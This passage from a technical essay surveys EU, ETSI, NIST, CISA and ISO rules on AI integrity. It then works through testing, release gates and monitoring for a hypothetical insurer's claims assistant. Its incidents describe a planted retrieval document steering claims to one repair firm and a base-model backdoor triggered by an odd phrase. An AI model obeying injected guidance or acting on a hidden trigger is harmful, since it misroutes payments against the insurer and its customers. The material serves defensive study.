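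The Act's recital on this duty extends it to the whole lifecycle but mainly covers leaks, theft and unauthorised access. These mostly threaten confidentiality, and an outsider can poison web pages without stealing anything. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 also calls for developers to check their training data for signs of tampering. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code can use it as evidence of compliance. Most of that evidence goes to the EU's AI Office, so the insurer may never see it.

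### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted this standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it. According to ETSI, it began as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It is now a "European Standard", which is voluntary to follow. Estonia's catalogue entry for it lists no related directive or regulation, which suggests that following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Only harmonised standards that the EU lists in its Official Journal create that presumption.

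ETSI's standard *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) covers more of a system's life than most of the other texts. It sets out 13 principles in five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Under these principles, organisations should, among other things, track and protect their assets, secure the supply chain, document data, models and prompts, monitor the system's behaviour, and dispose of data and models properly.

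Many of the detailed provisions originated in a code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. The code requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share, and to record the web address and date of any page they collect for training. The stated reason is that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

The UK code also requires developers of hosted models to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Under the code, operators should be able to restore a known good state after an attack. An auditor could check most of this from hashes, data records, test reports and logs. An ETSI companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess conformance.

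### Guidance from US agencies

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many US organisations use, groups security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies these functions to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the work on securing AI systems directly concerns their integrity. The profile is voluntary, and its functions apply across the AI lifecycle. A company can use it to document its current practices, set a target, and show its progress towards that target.

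NIST's control overlays are more specific. US federal agencies must apply security controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular type of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers, which together cover development and use. One control in the catalogue, SI-7, requires checks for unauthorised changes to software and information. An overlay could specify that these checks cover model weights and system prompts. Private companies don't have to use the overlays, but an agency could require its contractors to use them. Assessors check the controls by examining records, interviewing staff and running tests.

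In May 2025, the US cyber-defence agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI data security, which is not legally binding. It covers data security from planning to monitoring, including the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift. Its recommendations include tracking provenance, verifying hashes and signing approved dataset revisions, all of which leave records that an auditor can inspect.

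The guidance also encourages customers to consider asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of *known* compromised data. A supplier can honestly sign this after searching its data for the compromised data that researchers have reported. If nobody has reported Hartwell's 250 pages, the model will still recommend Hartwell even though the certificate is accurate.

### ISO/IEC standards

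ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary for the main international security standards, defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". This is closer to Schneier's broad sense than to NIST's definition of data integrity. A company that promises "integrity" in a contract should therefore say which definition it means.

ISO/IEC 27001 (2022) sets requirements for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) does the same for managing AI. Both are voluntary, and independent auditors can certify an organisation against them. ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI systems from design to operation, with controls for data provenance and monitoring. ISO/IEC 27001 covers an organisation's information generally and isn't organised around the stages of a model's life. Auditors examine policies, risk assessments and records showing that staff followed them. Because they certify the organisation's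 processes, a company can meet the requirements and still serve a poisoned model.

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) lists qualities of the AI system itself, such as functional correctness and robustness, that a buyer can specify at any stage. It sets no pass mark, so the buyer has to choose one and ask for test results.

### What the texts cover

The table shows what each text asks for. "Outcome" means that it demands a result without prescribing how to achieve it.

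| | AI Act, Article 15 | ETSI EN 304 223 | NIST profile and overlays | CISA and NSA guidance | ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Provenance** | Left to other articles | Records of data, models and prompts | Supply-chain controls | Central topic | Control on data provenance |
| **Tampering** | Outcome | Hashes and protection of assets | Integrity checks | Hashes and signatures for data | Access and change controls |
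| **Poisoning** | Outcome, named | Source records and testing | Part of securing AI systems | Central topic | Through risk assessment |
| **Drift** | Outcome, plus the rule on feedback loops | Monitoring of behaviour | Continuous monitoring | Central topic | Monitoring |
| **Input manipulation** | Outcome, but prompt injection not named | Named, including indirect prompt injection | Part of securing AI systems | Little | Through risk assessment |
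| **Recovery** | Backup or fail-safe plans as an option | Restoring a known good state | A function of its own | Little | Backups and incident plans |

The voluntary texts mostly prescribe activities, which an auditor can verify, while the binding one mostly prescribes outcomes. Prescribing outcomes lets providers choose their methods but makes it harder for them to know when they have done enough. The harmonised standards, which are delayed, are supposed to make that clearer.

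### Demands that no test can establish

Some of the requirements are fairly easy to test. If a provider declares that its system answers 95% of a defined set of questions correctly, testing it on a random sample of them can confirm or refute the claim.

A provider can test its model's resilience to data poisoning against known attacks, but it can't establish that the model has no backdoor, because of the limits shown by the undetectable-backdoor theorem and the auditing experiments. Read strictly, the law would require a level of resilience that nobody can demonstrate. The words "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" suggest a milder reading, in which the provider must take the measures that a competent engineer would take. That is probably the only workable reading, though it means that a backdoored system can comply with the law.

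Providers also cannot prove on the day of release that AI systems will perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle", because part of the lifecycle is still to come. They can only show that they have a way to notice and correct a decline. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 is even stricter, defining robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No finite set of tests can establish this for a language model.

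Even good evidence may be about the wrong system. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that AI laws are written as if a model's name keeps referring to whatever the auditor tested. For example, in late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. It is still unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

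Rules that apply when a system changes face the same difficulty. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". The EU's exemption for older systems ends when their design changes significantly. A regulator who sees only a model's name and its answers can detect that something has changed, but can't easily tell whether the change was substantial.

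### Four proposals for the United States

Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* argues that companies can't defend against foreign intelligence services alone, and that market incentives won't produce the necessary research. It recommends four actions by the US government:

1. **Attack exercises.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, and specialist firms would separately try to poison models.
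2. **Voluntary security standards.** NIST would write them for the developers of the most advanced models, and cover theft and tampering together.
3. **An information-sharing centre.** Developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would warn one another about attacks. A White House plan already proposes a centre for infrastructure operators that use AI, but it leaves out the companies that develop the models.
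4. **New research programmes.** Agencies such as DARPA and IARPA would hire three programme managers, for detecting subversion, securing infrastructure, and AI control (limiting what a possibly corrupted model can do).

The exercises have a precedent in 1997, when an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US military networks and infrastructure. The team found defences so weak that the exercise helped lead to what later became US Cyber Command.

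The proposed standards would have three levels. The first would protect against an attack by about ten skilled professionals with up to $1 million, the second against about 100 people with up to $10 million and a year to work, and the third against 1,000 people with nearly $1 billion and several years. The requirements would include data provenance, approval by more than one person, and attestation of the model and system prompt.

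Banerjee and Aarne concede that strong infrastructure security may be expensive and slow development, so they would limit the standards to the most advanced developers. The exercises are also risky, because poisoning a real training run could ruin it and waste millions of dollars. They propose attacking a replica instead, but aren't sure it would be realistic enough. They also don't know how to run an exercise on pre-training data, where the poison has to survive all the later stages of training.

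Another objection is that voluntary measures may not reach the companies that most need them. A chief executive who wants a secretly loyal model is unlikely to invite inspectors. Banerjee and Aarne expect government purchasing to encourage companies to adopt the standards. They also suggest that the exercises could become compulsory in the third year for developers that have large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. Purchasing gives the government leverage over its suppliers, but a developer that sells mainly to consumers might still stay out.

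Making the three levels measurable is harder. They describe the attacker's resources, and it isn't obvious how an assessor would show that a company could withstand 1,000 people attacking it for several years. An exercise can prove that a weakness exists, but if the attack fails, the assessor learns only that this team didn't find a way in.

Data filters illustrate the problem. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker could backdoor a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens by poisoning about 0.0003% of them. A standard could require filters to catch 99.9%, but to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a filter would have to catch all of about 3,000 planted documents, and the result would apply only to poison that resembled them. An assessor can already check other parts of the proposed standards, such as signed checkpoints,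 matching hashes and approval by two people, so NIST could begin with those.

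## How would a team specify and test integrity for one system?

Suppose the insurer wants a second assistant, this time to sort home claims. About 1,000 arrive each day. The assistant reads each claim, retrieves the relevant handling guidelines, and puts the claim in one of five queues: fast payment, ordinary assessment, specialist assessment, fraud review, or a request for more information. It also has one tool, which pays claims in the fast queue. The language model runs on a provider's servers, and the insurer has never seen its weights. (The insurer's figures are invented, but the calculations work the same way with real ones.)

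In trials, the assistant picked the same queue as experienced handlers for 80% of claims. The insurer accepts this because a wrong queue usually delays a claim by only a day before a handler moves it. A wrong payment is harder to undo, so the tool needs stricter rules.

### The integrity statement

The team starts by writing down what it will check. The assistant has integrity as long as:

1. Every file in its configuration matches a hash that two authorised people approved, and the hosted model shows no unexplained change since its approval.
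2. It picks the queue an experienced handler would pick for at least 78% of new claims, and for at least 70% in each language and district.
3. It pays at most $2,500 per claim, and only into an account from the customer register.
4. It treats text in claims, e-mails and retrieved documents as information, never as instructions.
5. It doesn't favour any repair firm, and nobody at the insurer or the provider may approve a hidden exception.

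These requirements need different kinds of evidence. An ordinary program outside the model can enforce the payment rule on every attempt. The team can only estimate accuracy from a sample. For injected instructions and hidden favouritism, it can test only for attacks it knows about. The last two requirements are still useful because they define such behaviour in advance as an incident.

### Who may change what

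| Part | What the insurer records | Who may propose a change | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Dated version name and sample outputs | Platform engineer | Claims manager |
| System prompt | Text and hash | Prompt engineer | Claims manager |
| Guidelines for retrieval | Hash, author and date of each document | Guideline editor | Senior claims handler |
| Retrieval software | Version and settings | Platform engineer | Security engineer |
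| Payment tool | Code hash and payment limit | Payments engineer | Finance controller |
| Filters and sampling settings | Values | Platform engineer | Security engineer |
| Test cases and alarm thresholds | Hash | Test analyst | Security engineer |

The last row is easy to forget. Someone who can't get a bad version past the tests may be able to change the tests.

NIST is still developing its AI-specific controls, and its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists only a concept paper and an annotated outline so far. But the general catalogue already has a suitable control, *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, whose text is reproduced on myctrl.tools. It requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change, and makes both accountable for it. It also suggests rotating the duty, so that the same two people don't approve each other's changes for years.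 The insurer's deployment software enforces the rule by refusing any file without two valid signatures.

The two-person rule needs an exception for emergencies. Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces an older version of a related control, which drops the second approval when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. A misdirected claim is less serious, but the insurer can apply the same idea by letting anyone on duty switch off the payment tool or the whole assistant without a second approval. Two people must agree to switch it back on.

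None of this binds the provider, which can change the model without asking the claims manager. The insurer can choose a dated version, require the provider by contract to announce changes, and keep a second model, from another company, that has passed the same tests. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, similarly makes providers responsible for the model and the servers, and customers responsible for managing prompts, filtering content and detecting incidents in their own applications.

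### How many test cases?

The baseline consists of past claims, the correct queue for each, and the approved assistant's answers. Two handlers label each claim independently, and a third settles disagreements. The number of claims needed depends on how small a drop the team wants to detect.

Suppose a new version is right 77% of the time instead of 80%. The team accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% (a two-sided significance level) and wants 80% power to detect this fall. If each version gets its own random sample of claims, the number needed per version is

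*n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two accuracies, *z₁* = 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, and *z₂* = 0.84 to the 80% power. This gives

*n = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940*

The team would need 5,880 labelled claims in all. It would need about four times as many to detect a fall half as large, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference.

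With separate samples, one version may happen to get more of the easy claims. Running both versions on the same claims removes this source of luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for such paired tests. For right-or-wrong scores it becomes

*n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²*

where *b* is the share of claims that only the old version gets right, and *c* the share that only the new one gets right. Claims that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which version is better.

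If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, *b + c* would be 33.8% and the formula would again give 2,940. But versions of the same system usually get many of the same claims wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the expression in square brackets is often close to *p(1 − p)*. Here *p(1 − p)* is 0.16, so about 1,400 claims are enough. If a small prompt change affects correctness on only 10% of claims, the number drops to about 865. Pairing would need more claims than separate samples only if one version tended to succeed where the other failed.

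To analyse the results, the team can use McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends for paired pass-or-fail outcomes. Suppose that, out of 1,400 claims, only the old version is right on 133 and only the new version on 91. The new version has a net loss of 42 claims, or 3 percentage points:

*z = (133 − 91) / √(133 + 91) = 2.81*

A result this extreme would occur by chance about once in 200 tests. If the team had treated the same scores as separate samples, *z* would have been 1.93, just below the 1.96 the team needs.

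### Saving cases, and fooling oneself about them

Labelling claims takes handlers' time, but running the model again takes little effort, so the team can run each claim several times and average the results. This reduces the noise from the model's random choice of words, which Wang found is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Suppose the random choice of words accounts for 0.12 of the 0.16 variance. With four answers per claim from each version, the variance falls to 0.04 + 0.12/4 = 0.07, and 610 claims are enough. The number of model runs rises from 2,800 to 4,880.

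Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness. Doing so changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between questions, which triples in one of his examples. The insurer should test at the temperature it uses for customers.

All these sample sizes assume independent claims. If 300 of the 1,400 come from one hailstorm, a version that misreads hail damage will get many of them wrong, and the set contains less information than 1,400 independent claims would. When Miller allowed for related questions in a popular reading test, the standard error roughly tripled. Even if the insurer's standard error only doubled, it would need four times as many claims for the same precision. It can reduce the problem by sampling from the whole year and taking only a few claims per storm.

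Such errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. As a safeguard, its own method includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. The insurer can compare the approved assistant with itself 100 times. At the 5% level, about five comparisons should show a "significant" difference by chance. If 20 do, the team has underestimated the noise.

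### The release gate

If a gate releases every version that shows no statistically significant fall in accuracy, a team can get more versions through by testing less. A version that is 3 points less accurate would be released one time in five even with 1,400 test cases, and about four times in five with 200.

The insurer therefore puts the burden of proof on the new version. With 1,400 claims, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 2.1 points either way. The team releases a version only if the whole interval lies above a fall of 3 points, and rejects it if the whole interval lies below zero. In numbers of claims:

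- **Release** if the new version has a net loss of 12 claims or fewer.
- **Hold** if it loses 13 to 29.
- **Reject** if it loses 30 or more.

The version that lost 42 claims fails this gate. A version that is truly 3 points worse passes only about 2.5% of the time, but about one in five versions that are exactly as good as the old one also fail on the first attempt.

The team may want to test a held version on a second batch of claims. But as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains, using the 1.96 cutoff at every look raises the chance of a false result above 5%. With two equal batches, the chance is about 8%. A standard correction is to plan both looks in advance and use a cutoff of about 2.18 each time, which moves the limits for the first batch from 12 and 30 to about 9 and 33.

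Published gates also tend to have an outcome between pass and fail. *AgentAssay* (2026) sends inconclusive results to a person instead of blocking the release. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) releases a version only if every measure meets its target, and its example of grounds for immediate rejection is a score below 70% of a target. That example would be too lenient for the insurer, because with a target of 80%, a version that was right only 57% of the time would still go to manual review.

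*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) instead estimates the probability that the new version is at least 3 points worse. Its stricter profile sends the release to review at 40% and blocks it at 80%. In simulations with 200 cases, the estimate averaged 64% for worse versions and 25% for unchanged ones. A typical worse version would therefore go to a reviewer, who needs enough time and authority to reject it.

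The insurer adds two rules to the accuracy test. Any payment that breaks the limits, or any injection attack that succeeds in testing, blocks the release regardless of average accuracy. Each version must pass a comparison with both its predecessor and January's baseline. If versions were compared only with their predecessors, ten releases in a row could each get 12 more claims wrong, and accuracy would fall by more than 8 percentage points without any release failing.

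### Staged rollout

A version that passes the gate runs in shadow mode for a week before it can replace the old one. It sorts live claims alongside the old version, but only the old version's decisions take effect. Handlers need to judge only the claims that the two versions sort differently, since the others can't affect the comparison.

The new version then processes 5% of claims for three days, then 25%, and finally all of them. Until the last stage, a handler confirms every payment. The 5% stage is meant to catch crashes, timeouts and other failures that the test cases don't reproduce. It covers only about 150 claims, so it would usually miss a fall in accuracy of less than about 9 points.

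Anthropic missed the 3% drop in Claude Code until it ran a broader set of tests. It now promises gradual rollouts for changes that could make the model less capable, along with "soak periods" in which a change runs under observation for a while before it goes further. The insurer's rollout takes about two weeks, which is slow for a one-line prompt change, but an emergency fix can skip the stages if it restores a version that has already passed them.

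### Monitoring and alarm thresholds

If the team tests the assistant every day at the 5% level, it can expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05), and staff may soon stop taking them seriously. At the 0.1% level it can expect about 0.4 a year, or almost two if it runs five different tests each day.

The stricter level makes real changes harder to detect. If handlers check 200 of each day's claims, the standard error is 2.8 points. A lasting fall of 3 points would have about a 1% chance of triggering the 0.1% alarm on any given day, so the insurer would wait 11 weeks on average for an alarm.

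Small daily shortfalls can be added up instead. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends treating deployed models like a production line, with alarms that accumulate evidence over time. One long-established method of this kind is the cumulative sum. Let *z* be the number of standard errors by which today's accuracy falls short of 80%. The software updates a total *C*:

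*C = max(0, yesterday's C + z − 0.5)*

Ordinary good and bad days mostly cancel out, and the 0.5 pulls the total back towards zero. After a 3-point fall, *C* grows by about 0.56 a day. If the alarm goes off when *C* reaches 5, the team learns of the fall in about ten days and gets roughly one false alarm every two and a half years.

| Signal | How often | Alarm threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
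| File hashes | At every load | Any mismatch | Refuse to load the file |
| Model's log-probabilities | Hourly | *p* below 0.005% | Rerun the baseline cases |
| Accuracy on 200 new claims | Daily | *C* above 5 | Rerun the baseline cases |
| Retrieval of new documents | Daily | One document appears for over 2% of claims | A handler reads it |
| Blocked payments | Immediately | Any attempt to pay an unregistered account | Switch off the payment tool |
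| Complaints from handlers | Daily | Three similar ones | An engineer looks for a common cause |

The hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, so it needs a very low threshold. The permutation test would give almost nine false alarms a year at a threshold of 0.1%, compared with about 0.4 at 0.005%. Day-to-day comparisons like those of Chauvin and colleagues could miss a change that a provider introduces gradually over weeks, so the insurer also compares the readings with those from the day of approval.

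Complaints are on the list because Anthropic found that users' examples helped it isolate faults its own evaluations had missed.

After each approved change, the team must record a new baseline for these alarms. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated for one model does not certify anything about its replacement. The team keeps the January results for the release gate.

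For every claim, the log records the time, the user, the full prompt, the raw answer, the model's name, the retrieved documents and any tool calls. These are among the fields that CoSAI recommends. The raw answer matters because an investigator who repeats the prompt may get a different one. For payments, the log also records where the account number came from. The insurer keeps the log in append-only storage outside the engineers' control and limits who can read it because claims contain personal data.

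### An unannounced provider change

Suppose the hourly check detects a shift in the model's log-probabilities, but the provider has announced no change and all the insurer's hashes match.

Engineers resend the 1,400 baseline cases to the provider, bypassing the insurer's own software. They use the stored prompts, including the documents that the assistant retrieved in January. If the answers differ, the cause lies with the provider; otherwise, the engineers should look at the retrieval system or the insurer's software. This time accuracy is 77%, with a net loss of 42 claims, so the hosted model has become worse. The test doesn't show whether the provider changed the weights, a setting or the hardware.

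The engineer on duty switches off the payment tool and sends new claims to the backup model. If the provider still offers the earlier version, the team moves back to it, reruns the cases to confirm that the old behaviour has returned, and restores traffic in stages. If not, the changed model has to pass the release gate like any other new version, perhaps with a revised prompt. Handlers also recheck the claims sorted since the last normal reading, which would be about 250 claims if that reading was six hours earlier.

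The insurer can roll back without knowing the cause because it knows roughly when the change happened and has evidence of good behaviour before it. In September 2025, Anthropic rolled back a suspect change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the fault on that model. But the insurer can't restore weights it has never held, so it depends on the provider keeping the old version, or on its own backup.

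### A poisoned retrieval document

In June, an attacker uses the guideline editor's stolen password to add a document called "Storm claims: updated guidance" to the retrieval collection. The document instructs the assistant to put claims with invoices from Hartwell Repairs in the fast queue without an inspection. The senior handler approved it because it looked routine, and its hash and both signatures are valid.

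The next day, the retrieval alarm goes off because the assistant used this document for 9% of claims. A real storm guideline could also be used that often, so a handler reads the document and finds the sentence about Hartwell.

To confirm the cause, engineers run 100 recent claims with Hartwell invoices twice, once with the current document collection and once with last week's copy. The system sends 94 claims to the fast queue with the current collection and 22 with the old copy. The model, prompt and claims are the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the documents. If nobody had spotted the sentence, the team could have found the document containing it by repeatedly halving the set of new documents. With 64 new documents, it would remove 32, repeat the test, and continue with whichever half contained the problem. Six rounds would be enough if only one document caused the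 problem.

Someone switches off the payment tool at once. CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, so the team saves the collection and its index before quarantining the document. The team then restores last week's copy, adds back the 63 legitimate documents after reviewing them again, and resets the editor's password. The log lists every claim for which the assistant retrieved the false guidance, so handlers can reassess them and try to recover any improper payments.

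Rollback works here because the document never changed the model's weights.

### A suspected backdoor in the base model

In November, a handler notices that three inflated claims went straight to the fast queue, and that all three contain the odd phrase "with customary autumn regards". None of the automatic alarms has gone off. Accuracy is still 80%, and the log-probabilities match January's.

Three claims could be a coincidence, so the team designs a new test. It takes 30 ordinary claims that belong in other queues and prepares three versions of each:

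| Version of the claim | Sent to the fast queue |
|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 30 |
| With an equally odd phrase | 3 of 30 |
| With the suspicious phrase | 27 of 30 |

The effect remains when the engineers send the claims directly to the provider with a two-line prompt and no retrieved documents. It disappears when they use the other company's model. These results rule out the insurer's prompt and guidelines as the cause. The cause could still be a hidden instruction or filter on the provider's side, which only the provider can check. The test also can't show whether somebody planted the behaviour or the model learned it by accident.

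The answer makes little difference to containment. The insurer switches off payments and moves claims to the other model or to handlers. Blocking the phrase is a sensible extra step, but it isn't enough, because the model may respond to variants of it or to other triggers. The insurer keeps its logs and asks the provider to preserve the weights and training records, which the insurer can't copy itself.

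CoSAI recommends that teams respond to a compromised model by rolling back to "secure versions", but the insurer doesn't know of one. If the behaviour came from poisoned pre-training data, January's model already had it, and so may every earlier version trained on the same data. Returning to January's configuration would then restore the approved system with the backdoor still in it. The release gate wouldn't help either, because the old and new versions would behave alike.

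Rollback could still work if the provider traces the problem to a hidden instruction added on a known date, or to a late stage of training with a clean checkpoint before it. Otherwise the provider has to find the poisoned data and retrain from a point before the model saw it. Further training on clean examples might only suppress the response to the known phrase. The insurer can test a repaired model for that phrase and its variants, but it has no list of other triggers to try.

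In the meantime, the other company's model is probably the best replacement. It could still be compromised, since both companies may have collected the same poisoned web pages. I would keep a handler's approval on every payment while either model is in use, even though this removes much of the benefit of the fast queue.

The insurer also has to look much further back than in the other two incidents. The backdoor may have been active since the assistant's first day, so a log that keeps the full text of claims for only 90 days would miss most of the affected payments. The insurer can search the original claim files for the phrase, but this won't find fraudulent claims that used a different trigger.
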